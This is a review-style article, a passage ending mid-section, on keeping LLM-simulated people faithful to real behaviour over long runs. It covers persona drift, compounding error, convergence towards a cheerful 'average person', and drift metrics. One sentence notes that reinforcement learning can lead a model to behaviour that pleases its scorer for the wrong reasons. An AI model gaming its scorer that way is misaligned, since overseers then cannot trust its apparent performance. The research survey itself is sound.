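# Keeping LLM-driven simulations of people faithful over long runs: self-evaluation, human feedback and retraining

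## What an LLM-driven simulation is and what it means for one to stay faithful

An LLM-driven simulation is a computer model of people in which a large language model (LLM) chooses what each simulated person says or does at each step. An LLM is a program trained on large collections of text to continue the text it is given. Researchers use these simulations as stand-ins for patients, students, office workers, voters and households. Each simulated person is an agent, which consists of a language model, a persona (a written description of the person to play), a memory and a set of possible actions.

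Social scientists have simulated people for decades with agent-based models, in which programmers write explicit rules for each simulated person, such as when a worker looks for a new job. These rules are easy to inspect but cover only the situations the programmers foresaw. A language model can respond to almost any situation that can be described in words. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) made simulating people with language models widely known with a small game town of twenty-five agents that planned their days, chatted and spread invitations to a party.

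Because the design is flexible, nothing in it guarantees that the model's choices resemble those of real people. Each choice in a run also builds on the ones before it, so even a simulation that begins well may look quite different from human life after a hundred steps.

### One step of a simulation

*EconAgent* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2023), for example, simulates an economy of 100 agents. Each step represents one month, in which every agent decides whether to work and how much to spend.

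The step begins with an observation, in which the program collects what the agent is supposed to know. In a sample prompt from the project, the agent is Adam Mills, a 40-year-old New Yorker, and the month is February 2001. He worked as a professional athlete in January. If he keeps working, he can expect to earn $84,144.58 this month, less than before because wages have fallen across the market. He spent $49,825.69 last month and has $12,456.42 in savings. The prompt also lists his taxes, the price of essential goods and the interest rate.

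Next comes memory. Li and colleagues keep this simple. The model receives the previous month's exchange, and once a quarter it writes a short reflection on where the markets are heading. The agents of Park and colleagues accumulate far more memories than fit into a prompt, so the program has to select. It gives every stored memory three scores:

- recency, which decays by a factor of 0.995 for each game hour since the program last retrieved the memory;
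- importance, a rating from 1 (brushing teeth) to 10 (a break-up) that the language model assigns when the memory forms;
- relevance, a measure of how close the memory's text is in meaning to the current situation.

The program rescales each of the three scores to between 0 and 1, adds them, and puts the highest-ranking memories into the prompt until the space runs out. *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (2026) still describes agents with much the same design.

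The persona, the observation and the memories now form a single prompt that ends in a question. For Adam Mills, the model must answer with two numbers between 0 and 1: his willingness to work this month, and the share of his savings and income that he will spend on essential goods. If the first number is 0.8, the program puts him to work with a probability of 80 percent.

Ordinary program rules then work out the consequences. Hours of work become goods. If the agents want more goods than there are in stock, wages and prices rise by random amounts, up to 5 percent for wages and 10 percent for prices. The new wages, prices and savings go into next month's prompts, for Adam Mills and for everybody else. (Words like "decide" and "know" are shorthand here. Park and colleagues compare their agents to animated Disney characters, and disclaim any suggestion of real agency.)

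*SocioVerse2* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a platform for social simulation, describes the cycle with two equations. Behaviour B depends on the population P and the environment E, so B = f(P, E), where f is the language model or whatever else picks the actions. The environment then changes in response, so Eₜ₊₁ = g(Eₜ, Bₜ). The second equation is the one that matters for long runs, because it makes every output an input. If the agents spend too freely in March, they all face higher prices in April. In a conversation, the transcript serves as the environment. Once a simulated patient has said in the sixth turn that she feels fine, that sentence is part of the prompt for the seventh.

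Designs differ in how much they leave to the model. *Is AI Widening the Wage Gap?* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simulates 1,000 Chinese workers who each give a one-word answer every year. Employed workers can resist, migrate, upgrade or exit. Fixed rules determine what follows, such as a 21 percent raise for a worker who successfully upgrades their skills. In the simulated office in *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), agents plan their day, notice what nearby colleagues are doing, and choose among six activities, such as using the computer, having a meal or taking a break. A short list of options leaves less room for strange behaviour than free dialogue does, but it also makes the simulation's faithfulness depend more on the rules, which are themselves assumptions about people.

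### What the simulations are for, and how long they run

Social scientists use agents to try out hypotheses about how opinions polarise or how information spreads through a network. They do this largely because experiments with people are slow and expensive, and some would be unethical.

A second group of users needs practice partners and test subjects. Radmehr, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *To Align Long, Plan Short*, simulate students so that developers can test learning platforms and AI tutors before real students use them. Real classroom data are scarce, especially for the unusual students whom interventions often aim to help. Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, give the example of a trainee teacher who practises on a simulated pupil with attention difficulties before meeting a real class. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently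 Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, describe using simulated people as the environment in which developers train other AI systems, such as assistants.

Testing a policy is the most demanding use of a simulation. Hu and colleagues offer low-paid simulated workers a training subsidy of 3,000 yuan and compare the resulting wage gap with the gap in a run without the subsidy. Zhang and colleagues' platform can split a run at a chosen step into one branch with the intervention and one without. Such comparisons are informative only if the agents respond to the change roughly as people would.

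How faithful a simulation has to be therefore depends on its purpose. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) rank the uses in their review of the field, *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*. They see high value in games and role-play, where a good story matters more than an exact match with data. They consider exploring hypotheses defensible under certain conditions, including that the pattern persists when the prompts are reworded and when the model is changed. For explaining causes, they want the language model confined inside an explicit rule-based simulation, and they consider precise forecasts from unconstrained models unsupported. Zhang and colleagues, however, use simulated households and firms to estimate economic indices, though they tie the agents to real population data and news.

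Runs vary widely in length, which is better measured by how many times the output of one step feeds the next than by how much time is simulated. The conversations in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026), in which a simulated student tells a friend about the school day, have more steps than the labour market that Hu and colleagues simulate over five years.

| Simulation | One step | Length of a run |
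|---|---|---|
| Labour market (Hu and colleagues) | one year | 5 steps |
| Student talking to a friend (Leins and colleagues) | one message | 28 messages, half of them the student's |
| Chat, tutoring and counselling (Abdulhai and colleagues) | one turn | 10 to 60 turns |
| Students in a pharmacy simulation and a physics game (Radmehr and colleagues) | one action | up to 61 and 185 actions |
| Office (Cheng and colleagues) | one activity, lasting one to tens of minutes | an eight-hour day |
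| Household economy (Li and colleagues) | one month | 240 steps (20 years) |

### Fidelity, consistency and plausibility

People who call a simulation "realistic" may mean any of three things.

Fidelity is how closely simulated behaviour matches records of the real people or population it represents. Cheng and colleagues define it as the extent to which simulated activity reproduces "patterns observed in real human activity traces". A simulation can match a population without matching the individuals in it. Suppose half the staff of an office eat lunch at their desks every day and the other half never do. If each simulated worker flips a coin every noon to decide, the simulation gets the office total right on average but gets every individual's habits wrong. Fidelity also depends on the time scale. A simulated worker might spend the right number of hours at the computer but switch tasks ten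 times as often as a real one.

A fair test of fidelity needs held-out human data, meaning data that nobody used to build or correct the simulation. Radmehr and colleagues, for example, have logs from 249 students who played the physics game. They use 140 students' logs to develop their simulated students and keep the other 109 for the test.

Consistency is how well an agent agrees with its persona and with its own earlier behaviour. Abdulhai and colleagues point out that these are separate requirements. An agent can invent a detail that fits its persona, then contradict that detail ten turns later. Consistency is easy to measure because checking it takes only the persona and the transcript. A high score is weak evidence about real people because the check uses no human records.

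Plausibility is how reasonable the behaviour looks to a judge, human or machine. Park and colleagues made it their stated goal, using the word "believable", and it remains the field's usual test. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), a critical review, counts 15 papers out of 35 that rely only on such subjective judgements. Language models write fluent, sensible text, which can make simulated behaviour look plausible even when it doesn't match how people act. Real people forget appointments, turn down good offers and stick with bad study habits, and a judge may well rate such behaviour as unreasonable.

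A simulated patient with depression can be consistent and plausible without being faithful. According to Abdulhai and colleagues, language models in this role tend to be "cured" within a few turns, becoming cheerful after some kind words from the therapist. This is inconsistent with the persona and unrealistic for someone with depression. Suppose a developer fixes the problem so thoroughly that the patient never improves, whatever the therapist does and however many sessions go by. This patient is perfectly consistent, and each reply may be plausible on its own. But the patient may not be faithful, because some real patients do improve, and many open up slowly as they come to trust the therapist. *Empirically Grounded Behavioral Adaptivity for LLM-Based Virtual Patients in Psychotherapy Training* (2026) describes a patient designed to begin guarded and gradually disclose more. Abdulhai and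 colleagues acknowledge that their own approach, which rewards adherence to a fixed persona, may penalise justified changes of this sort. Records of real patients are needed to determine how much change is right, and how fast.

Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues make the same distinction for simulated pupils with symptoms of ADHD (attention deficit hyperactivity disorder). An agent can express its persona consistently and still misrepresent the people it portrays. Some authentic traits appear only in certain situations, so a simulated pupil who shows every symptom in every exchange would be consistent but inaccurate.

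### Initial misfit and drift

A simulation can be wrong from the start or go wrong later. Initial misfit is the gap between simulated and human behaviour at the start of a run. Drift is the change in simulated behaviour as the run goes on. Researchers can measure drift against the agent's own behaviour at the start or against human records, so they need to state which baseline they use.

A made-up example shows why the baseline matters. Suppose 10 percent of real workers look for a new job in the first month of a period and 20 percent in the last. In simulation A, 30 percent of agents look for a job every month. Its initial misfit is 20 percentage points and its drift from the opening is zero, yet its distance from the human records shrinks to 10 points because the people changed. In simulation B, 10 percent of agents look for a job every month. It starts with no misfit and has zero drift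 from its opening, but it ends 10 points from the human records. Both simulations would pass a test that checked only for stability.

Studies of persona drift often use the first baseline. Leins and colleagues define drift as a progressive divergence from the assigned role, but they measure it against the agent's score in the opening stretch of the same conversation. That is sensible when the task is to keep a character steady, but it doesn't show whether the character resembled a real student to begin with.

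The two problems can also make each other worse. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) studies simulated debates in which agents hold an opinion, read other people's messages and then revise the opinion. It treats the starting opinion and the revision as separate things to get right. Even when a run starts from real participants' opinions, each slightly wrong revision becomes the starting point of the next round, and the agents may end up holding opinions from which the model can no longer produce human-like revisions. The paper calls this risk "simulation drift". Simulations can also become less faithful for other reasons, such as the persona's fading influence in a long conversation.

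### Three kinds of correction

Most attempts to keep a simulation faithful use a correction loop, in which an evaluator judges the simulated behaviour and that judgement changes what the agents do next.

In self-evaluation, a language model called a judge scores the simulated behaviour during the run. The judge may be the same model that plays the agent, prompted to criticise its own draft, or a separate one that monitors the conversation. In the set-up of Leins and colleagues, four judges use a psychological questionnaire to rate the latest stretch of dialogue after every four messages. The program can then add a one- or two-sentence reminder of the persona to the agent's prompt, insert the full persona again, or have a monitor model write a short instruction about the specific behaviour that has departed from the persona. These corrections leave the agent's model unchanged and, in this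 set-up, alter its prompt only for the next reply. The approach needs few resources and works with models that outsiders cannot modify, but a judge may have the same misconceptions about people as the agent and so give unrealistic behaviour a high score.

With human feedback, people do the judging. Users or experts can score an action, rewrite it, or intervene to alter the simulation. *What Limits LLM-based Human Simulation* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a general scheme in which every round includes an expert assessment and a separate comparison with a dataset of human behaviour. The two should be kept separate because a person who finds a transcript convincing has judged only its plausibility. A therapist's opinion of a simulated patient may rest on long experience, but it is not a record of what patients did. Human review also takes time, and a simulation with thousands of agents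 produces far more actions than anyone can read.

Retraining changes the model itself, so the effect lasts beyond the next prompt. A language model's behaviour depends on a very large set of internal numbers, its weights, and training adjusts them. Some platforms build this into the loop, such as the one that Tang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *GenSim*, describe. The methods differ in what they need:

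- Supervised fine-tuning needs examples of good responses. The training program shows the model a prompt and the desired response, and shifts the weights so that this response becomes more likely. The examples can be logs of real people or actions that a judge has rewritten.
- Reinforcement learning needs only a score. The model produces responses of its own, a scorer rates them, and the training program makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The model can thus find behaviour that nobody wrote down for it, including behaviour that pleases the scorer for the wrong reasons.
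- Reward-ranked fine-tuning lies between these. The model generates many outputs, a scorer accepts some and discards the rest, and the model then trains on the accepted ones as if they were given examples.

Radmehr and colleagues apply the last method to whole sessions of simulated student behaviour, using two different scorers. When there is enough data, the scorer accepts a session if it resembles the logs of real students with the same profile. When there are only three real sessions per profile, a larger language model scores the session against a checklist instead. The training procedure is the same, but the first scorer moves the simulated students closer to the logs, while the second moves them closer to the larger model's judgement of how such students behave.

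## How simulated agents depart from human behaviour over many steps

A simulation that begins well can go wrong later for several reasons. An early mistake can put an agent in a situation where further mistakes are more likely. The persona can lose influence as the conversation gets longer. The model can return to the helpful manner its developer trained into it. Agents that talk to one another can also become more alike. These effects often occur together, and few experiments separate them cleanly.

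### Compounding error

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, studied programs that learn to act by copying recordings of an expert. One of their test cases was a racing video game. Recordings of a good player show how to drive a car that is already well placed on the track. Once the program strays towards the edge, it has few examples to copy, so it is more likely to steer wrongly again and move even further from anything in the recordings.

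A language model that plays a person has much the same problem. It may accurately imitate a pupil's answer to a teacher's opening question, but after it has given ten slightly odd answers, the conversation may no longer resemble any that a real pupil has had.

Ross and Bagnell proved a limit on the damage, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write as

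J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

Here π is the program's way of choosing actions, π* is the expert's, and J is the expected total cost of a run of T steps. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, which in a simulation could be 1 whenever the agent does something its real counterpart would not. The error rate ε is the probability that the program chooses differently from the expert, averaged over the situations the expert gets into.

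The chance that the program makes a mistake during the run is at most T × ε. The error rate doesn't measure what happens after a mistake, because the expert never got into those situations, so the worst case is a cost of 1 on every remaining step, or at most T in total. Multiplying this total by the chance of a mistake gives the bound of T²ε.

Suppose the program errs once in a thousand choices, so ε = 0.001. Over 10 steps, the extra cost is at most 10² × 0.001 = 0.1. Over 100 steps, it is at most 100² × 0.001 = 10, so a run ten times as long has a bound a hundred times as high. If the program instead errs once in a hundred choices, the bound for 100 steps is 100. That is the cost of getting every step wrong, so the bound no longer rules anything out.

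Some problems do behave this badly. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen, in which a program predicts a sequence and uses each prediction as the input for the next. For example, if each yes-or-no answer depends on the previous one, a slip makes the program's answers wrong until a second slip happens to correct them. With a one-in-a-hundred chance of a slip at each step, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 0.5 expected wrong answers in 10 steps and about 29 in 100 steps. If each slip affected only its own step, the figures would be 0.1 and 1.

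How fast the extra cost grows depends largely on whether mistakes can be undone. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the run if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues show that the extra cost is then at most uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the situations that the program itself reaches. If an expert could recover from any mistake within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to the length of the run. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without additional assumptions, no learning algorithm can avoid quadratic growth.

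Simulations probably differ a good deal in how easily an agent can recover from an error. A household that overspends in one simulated month can save in the next, but a patient's mistaken remark stays in the transcript. ε is also hard to estimate for most simulations, because a real person might reasonably do any of several things at a given step. The bound is more useful as a warning that a model can predict people's next action well and still simulate them badly over a hundred steps.

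Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *DEBATE*, come fairly close to testing this on language models. They recruited 2,792 people in the United States and put them into groups of four, each with one controversial statement to discuss, such as "Angels are real." In each of three rounds, participants wrote a short public post and then chatted with one other member of the group. The researchers built an agent for each participant from that person's demographic details, opening opinion and first post. They then ran the agents in three ways:

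- The agent writes the next message in the real conversation, so everything it has to go on came from people.
- The public posts are real, but the agents generate the conversations.
- The agents generate everything after the first post.

The agents matched the real participants less closely in each successive set-up. GPT-4o mini was the closest match overall of the six models, but the average gap in stance between its agents' messages and their human counterparts' grew from 1.13 points in the first set-up to 1.25 in the second and 1.30 in the third, on a scale from −2.5 to +2.5. All six models did worse with a fully simulated history than with a real one.

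Compounding error would produce this result, but there could be another reason for it. An agent that reads the real conversation has more clues about what its counterpart will say next, which would help even if errors never compounded. The initial misfit is also large, since 1.13 points of the 1.30-point gap were already there when the whole history was human.

### The persona loses influence

A persona is usually in the system prompt, a block of standing instructions at the start of the prompt. Everything the agent and its partners say comes after it, so the persona makes up less and less of the text.

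In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration that such instructions lose their effect over a conversation. They had two copies of a chatbot talk for eight rounds under different instructions. For example, one had to answer everything in French and the other had to be joyful. To test the French speaker at a given round, they replaced its partner's message with a fixed question, such as what it does in London as a tourist, and scored the answer with a language detector. Across 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its instructions less and less as the rounds went on. It also began to follow its partner's instructions, which it could only pick up from the way the partner talked.

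Li and colleagues suspected that the model's attention mechanism causes it to follow its system prompt less as a conversation goes on. When a language model produces the next word, it gives every earlier piece of text a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The researchers tracked the share that went to the system prompt in one component of a smaller model. This share stayed roughly level while the model was writing a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next, whereas evenly spread attention would make it shrink smoothly with every word. The partner's text therefore seems to draw more attention away from the instructions than the model's own text does. The researchers present the attention explanation as a hypothesis, since they showed only that attention to the prompt and obedience to it decline together.

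Those models are now several generations old, but newer ones show the same effect. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven newer models play eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, in dialogues of more than 100 rounds. They cut off each dialogue at ten evenly spaced points and asked the same test questions after each cut, so that only the preceding conversation differed. A judge model rated the agents' knowledge of the character's background, their style and whether they stayed in character. All three ratings fell as the dialogues went on, and they fell faster when the user asked for practical help, such as a recipe or a travel plan, than when the user interviewed the character about itself.

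The persona had less effect as the dialogues went on, even though it was in the prompt the whole time. The longest dialogue came to about 110,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the model can take in 262,000, so the model's input limit does not explain the decline.

*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) points out that a model can stop speaking as a character even when the conversation still contains all the information about that character. The paper removes the persona from its privileged place in the system prompt, leaves the earlier conversation intact, and finds that the distinction between having the information and speaking as the character matters.

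### Stable self-descriptions, changing behaviour

The same gap appears when researchers ask an agent about itself. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) gave seven models personas with high, moderate or low levels of ADHD symptoms, or no persona at all. Each agent talked about its working day for 18 turns with a neutral partner that asked simple follow-up questions. After turns 6, 12 and 18, the agent rated itself on an ADHD questionnaire. Three judge models, which did not see the persona, filled in the matching observer's form based on the conversation so far. Both forms give a score from 0 to 36.

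| Persona | Who rates | Turn 6 | Turn 12 | Turn 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High symptoms | the agent | 28.2 | 28.4 | 28.4 |
| High symptoms | observers | 17.5 | 15.3 | 14.0 |
| Moderate symptoms | the agent | 16.8 | 17.1 | 16.8 |
| Moderate symptoms | observers | 13.2 | 11.7 | 10.8 |
| No persona | the agent | 14.9 | 15.2 | 15.3 |
| No persona | observers | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

The agents' descriptions of themselves hardly changed while observers saw their symptoms fade, so a developer who checks on agents by asking them who they are would notice nothing wrong. The decline varied by model. For the high-symptom persona, observer-rated symptoms fell by 5.5 points with GPT 5.1 and 1.6 points with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

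The bottom rows of the table also show that self-reports were a poor guide to behaviour even before any drift. Agents without any persona gave themselves a moderate score on the questionnaire, yet observers saw almost no symptoms in them.

The decline may have causes other than a weakening of the persona itself. The conversation may have moved on to subjects where symptoms rarely come up, or the bland partner may have given the agent little reason to show them. The judges were also rating a longer text each time and may have averaged over it. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues ruled out this averaging explanation in a follow-up with nine exchanges per conversation, where the judges rated each stretch of three exchanges separately. The high-symptom persona's rating still fell by 4.0 points in open conversation.

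When the researchers replaced the partner with fixed questions about lessons, group work and homework, the loss shrank to 0.1 points. This result supports the idea that agents in open conversation lack occasions to show their symptoms. But the fixed questions could also work as reminders that draw out the very behaviour that the judges score, as the researchers acknowledge. Either way, a teacher who practises on such a pupil in open conversation meets one whose difficulties seem to fade within minutes. (Leins and colleagues, whose corrections come up later, found drift in newer models too.)

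The judge models may be less reliable on long conversations than on single narratives. Five psychologists rated 20 texts on the same form and agreed closely with the judge models, but those texts were all single narratives. In the 18-turn conversations, the judge models agreed with one another less at each checkpoint.

### The pull back to the assistant

Much of the evidence suggests that when an agent departs from its persona, its behaviour tends to shift in particular directions rather than at random. Developers train chat models on human ratings that reward helpful and harmless answers. Abdulhai and colleagues point out that this training often produces an overly cheerful character, like the quickly "cured" patient described earlier. An agent can also show more ability than its persona should have, as when a simulated high-school student suddenly reasons like a postgraduate.

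Luz de Araujo and colleagues also ran each model without a persona to measure the direction of drift. In personality interviews, the agents' traits moved away from those of the assigned character and towards those of the plain model. Agents with a persona were at first more willing than the plain model to answer harmful requests, but their refusal rate rose towards the plain model's over the dialogue.

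One possible reason, described in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), is that the "assistant" is itself a loosely specified fictional character, which the model fills in from its training data. On this view, two models talking with no human to steer them settle into whatever mode their training reinforced most. That would be a concern for social simulations, where models usually talk only to other models.

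But the assistant's manner is less stable in some conversations than in others. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in a model's internal activity that tracks how assistant-like it is, and follows it over conversations of up to 15 turns between Qwen 3 32B and a simulated user. The model stayed within its usual range in conversations about coding or writing, but moved well away from the assistant end in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI and self-awareness. Because Qwen was playing the assistant, this doesn't show what a simulated patient would do, but it does suggest that a model playing the counsellor in a simulated session could drift too.

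### Sameness and agreement

Simulated people can be too alike even if they never interact. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, used 2.12 million interactions recorded over three months from 200 users of the Chinese video platform Kuaishou. They gave language models a user's profile and real history and asked what the user did next: whether they liked a video, how long they watched, what they wrote to customer service. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 44.6 out of 100. The task is hard for people too, as three human annotators with the same information scored 56.1 on a sample of the tasks.

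The models' errors had a pattern, which Chen and colleagues call convergence towards a positive "average person":

- **Too active.** Real users took up fewer than 10 percent of their opportunities to like, share, buy and so on. Simulators such as Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3 Flash overestimated engagement by 40 to 60 percent.
- **Too pleasant.** Real customers often wrote angrily to customer service. Simulated ones were mostly neutral or positive, and more polite.
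- **Too similar.** The researchers compared how much one user's behaviour varies with how much users differ from one another. The ratio was about 0.29 for real users and between 0.7 and 0.87 for simulated ones, so two simulated users differed only slightly more than two samples of the same user.

The models did use personal history. Their accuracy on yes-or-no actions fell by about half when the researchers removed a user's history or replaced it with another user's. But extending the history from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens brought no consistent improvement, so more data about a person doesn't reliably produce a more individual simulation.

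These departures are a bias at every step rather than drift in the strict sense, because the models always worked from real histories and never from their own earlier output. The bias may well grow once a simulation runs on its own output, but Chen and colleagues did not test this.

Interaction between agents also makes their opinions more alike. Chuang and colleagues compared 31 human groups with simulated copies run on GPT-4o mini, in which the agents generated everything after the first post. The spread of opinion within the simulated groups shrank, both in public posts and in the opinions agents reported privately. In the human groups, neither measure changed detectably over three rounds of discussion.

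People did influence one another. Participants whose first partner disagreed with them tended to move towards that partner, with a correlation of 0.38 for public posts, compared with 0.50 for the agents. Participants with extreme views also tended to become more moderate, and again the agents did so more regularly. The agents thus exaggerate tendencies that people have. The simulated groups lack the variation of the human ones, in which some people hold to their views or move the other way, so the spread of opinions persists.

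The direction in which simulated groups' opinions move is less predictable than their convergence. Earlier studies found that agents drifted towards the scientifically correct view, whatever opinion their personas started with. In Chuang and colleagues' experiment, where most of the statements were false, the agents' public posts became more favourable to the statements, while their private opinions stayed the same on average. The experiment used one small model from 2024 on seven topics, and newer models may well move differently.

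Telling the agents to disagree is not a simple fix, because it can make their personas less stable. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* cites an experiment by Baltaji and colleagues in which instructions that encouraged debate had this effect.

### Does drift level off?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that a simulation doesn't keep getting worse, contrary to what one would expect if errors compound. They tested small and medium-sized open models on two kinds of task. In one, the model rewrote a passage for eight turns under fixed rules while the user kept making requests that conflicted with those rules. In the other, it played a customer shopping or booking a flight.

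At every turn, the researchers compared the model's probabilities for the next token with those of GPT-4.1, a stronger model that received the same conversation and the original goal. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Dₜ = Σ q(y) log [q(y) / p(y)]

where q(y) is the tested model's probability for token y, p(y) is GPT-4.1's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. It is zero when the two models agree completely.

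The divergence went up and down but didn't climb steadily. Dongre and colleagues fitted the change from one turn to the next as a linear function of the current divergence, Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + bDₜ. If b is negative, divergence tends to fall when it is above −a/b and rise when it is below. For Llama 3.1 70B, a was 15.5 and b was −1.05, which puts this level at about 14.8. The researchers interpret the negative slope as a restoring force.

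That interpretation is stronger than the data allow. A slope of about −1 would also appear if the divergence at each turn were an independent random draw around a fixed average, with nothing pulling the model back. The result does suggest that little divergence accumulated over eight turns, but a slow trend could easily go undetected in such a short, noisy series.

*Stable Personas* seems to contradict this, since observers' ratings there kept falling up to the last turn. The two studies measure different things, however.

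| Study | What the agent's behaviour is compared with | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dongre and colleagues | GPT-4.1's predictions for the same conversation | about 8 to 10 turns | no steady rise |
| Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (*Stable Personas*) | observers' ratings of the same agent at turn 6 | 18 turns | decline up to the last turn |
| Luz de Araujo and colleagues | the assigned character, and the same model without a persona | more than 100 rounds | away from the character, towards the plain model |
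| Chuang and colleagues | the real people whom the agents copy | 3 rounds | agents converge, people do not |

Dongre and colleagues' reference model, GPT-4.1, bases its predictions on the conversation so far, including any earlier drift. If a simulated customer becomes oddly patient by the fifth turn, GPT-4.1 may well predict more patience. The divergence between the two models can therefore stay the same at each turn while the conversation moves further from anything a real customer would say. In Ross and colleagues' terms, a constant divergence resembles a constant error rate ε, which is compatible with a rising total cost.

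*Stable Personas* uses a fixed reference, so it can detect gradual change. The high-symptom persona's decline was slowing, from a loss of 2.2 points between the first two checkpoints to 1.3 between the last two. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues leave open whether it would have levelled off.

Both results could be right. If an agent drifts towards the plain assistant, the drift has to slow down as it gets close, because there is little persona left to lose. A plateau of this kind would not mean that the agent had kept its persona. An agent's behaviour can also be stable but fit the persona poorly from the start. In Dongre and colleagues' customer simulations, a judge model gave the uncorrected agents average scores of only 2.7 to 2.9 out of 5 for how well they fitted their assigned customer and goal.

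Only Chuang and colleagues compared the agents with records of real people, and their runs were short, so it is still unclear how the agents' distance from human behaviour changes over hundreds of steps. The answer also depends on how much people themselves change. Chen and colleagues measured how much the topics their Kuaishou users engaged with changed from one day to the next, on a scale from 0 (the same topics) to 1 (no topics in common). Real users averaged 0.63, while the synthetic people in LoCoMo, a widely used set of generated long-term conversations, averaged 0.17. The comparison is rough because video logs differ from conversations, but it suggests that simulated people can also be wrong by changing too little.

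## Measuring drift against a human reference

Researchers can only tell whether a simulation is moving away from human behaviour if they have records of people over a comparable stretch of time. With such records, the measurement takes five steps:

1. Choose the behaviour that matters for the simulation's purpose.
2. Obtain human records that cover the same stretch of time as the run.
3. Choose measures of how far the simulated behaviour is from the recorded behaviour.
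4. Estimate how far two halves of the human data are from each other.
5. Compare the agents with people in an early window of the run and again in a late one.

### Choosing the behaviour and finding records

Simulating an office to plan its meeting rooms requires agents that talk to colleagues at realistic times of day, while studying interruptions requires agents that switch between tasks about as often as people do. Cheng and colleagues group such properties by time scale. At the finest scale, they measure how long each activity lasts, which activity follows which, and how often particular sequences of three or four activities occur. Over longer periods, they measure how people divide their time within two-hour windows and over a whole day, and how much a person's days vary.

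Researchers compute most of these measures both for individuals and for the population. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, tested eleven models and found that a closer match to individuals doesn't reliably bring a closer match to the population. One can even improve while the other worsens. Single steps are also worth checking. Pohl and colleagues criticise simulated debates whose developers look only at the overall outcome and never test whether one agent's change of mind resembles a person's.

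Suitable records are scarce. The American Time Use Survey asks each respondent to recall one day, and its British counterpart collects diaries covering two days. When Cheng and colleagues looked for existing data on which to repeat their office study, the best candidates were two projects that had recorded residents at home for a month or more.

The records should also come from the setting that the simulation represents. Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2025), in *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, trained a small model to imitate users of the social network X. On a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 1, its replies scored 0.24 against real ones in English and 0.02 in German. The German data set was much smaller, so the language itself may not be the reason for the lower score. They argue that researchers should measure realism in the setting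 where they fitted the agents, and report it alongside any conclusions from the simulation.

Without human records, a developer can still measure whether a run is coherent. In *E2Sim*, Gong, Yin and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 days of everyday life and had a language model rate, among other things, whether changes in an agent's goals followed from its earlier experience. They state that these scores measure coherence within the simulated world, not fidelity to real individuals.

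### Total variation distance

The simplest measures compare how two groups divide their time. In an invented example, people and agents in an office divide theirs among five activities. The numbers are percentages of the time in each window.

| | Computer | Conversation | Meal | Break | Out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, early | 50 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Agents, early | 55 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
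| People, late | 45 | 25 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Agents, late | 40 | 40 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The total variation distance between two distributions P and Q is half the sum of the differences between their shares:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|

where the sum runs over all activities a. In the early window, the agents spend 5 points too much on the computer and 5 points too little on breaks, so the distance is ½ × (0.05 + 0.05) = 0.05. This means that 5 percent of the agents' time would have to move to a different activity to match the human shares. The formula halves the sum because each misplaced minute counts twice, once where it is surplus and once where it is missing. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common.

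Cheng and colleagues compute total variation but mostly report a related measure, the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

Here M is the average of P and Q, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that Dongre and colleagues used to compare two models. JS is also 0 for identical distributions, and its maximum is 1 with logarithms to base 2. Between those endpoints, JS divergence and total variation distance can differ considerably. For the late window of the example, the total variation distance is 0.15 but the JS divergence is only about 0.03, so a JS value near 0 may not mean that the drift is small.

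Neither measure captures the order of activities if researchers apply it only to shares of time, so an agent that switches tasks far too often can still score well. To catch this, researchers can compare how often each activity follows another, or count the switches. Free text has no fixed list of activities, so researchers compare features such as topic or sentiment, or test whether a program can recognise the speaker.

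### Density and coverage

Averages can also hide a lack of variety. If every agent in a simulated class behaves like the most typical student, each run looks realistic, but the unusual students are missing. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) introduced two measures for this problem, originally to evaluate generated images. Density measures whether generated examples are near real ones, and coverage measures whether all kinds of real example have a generated one nearby.

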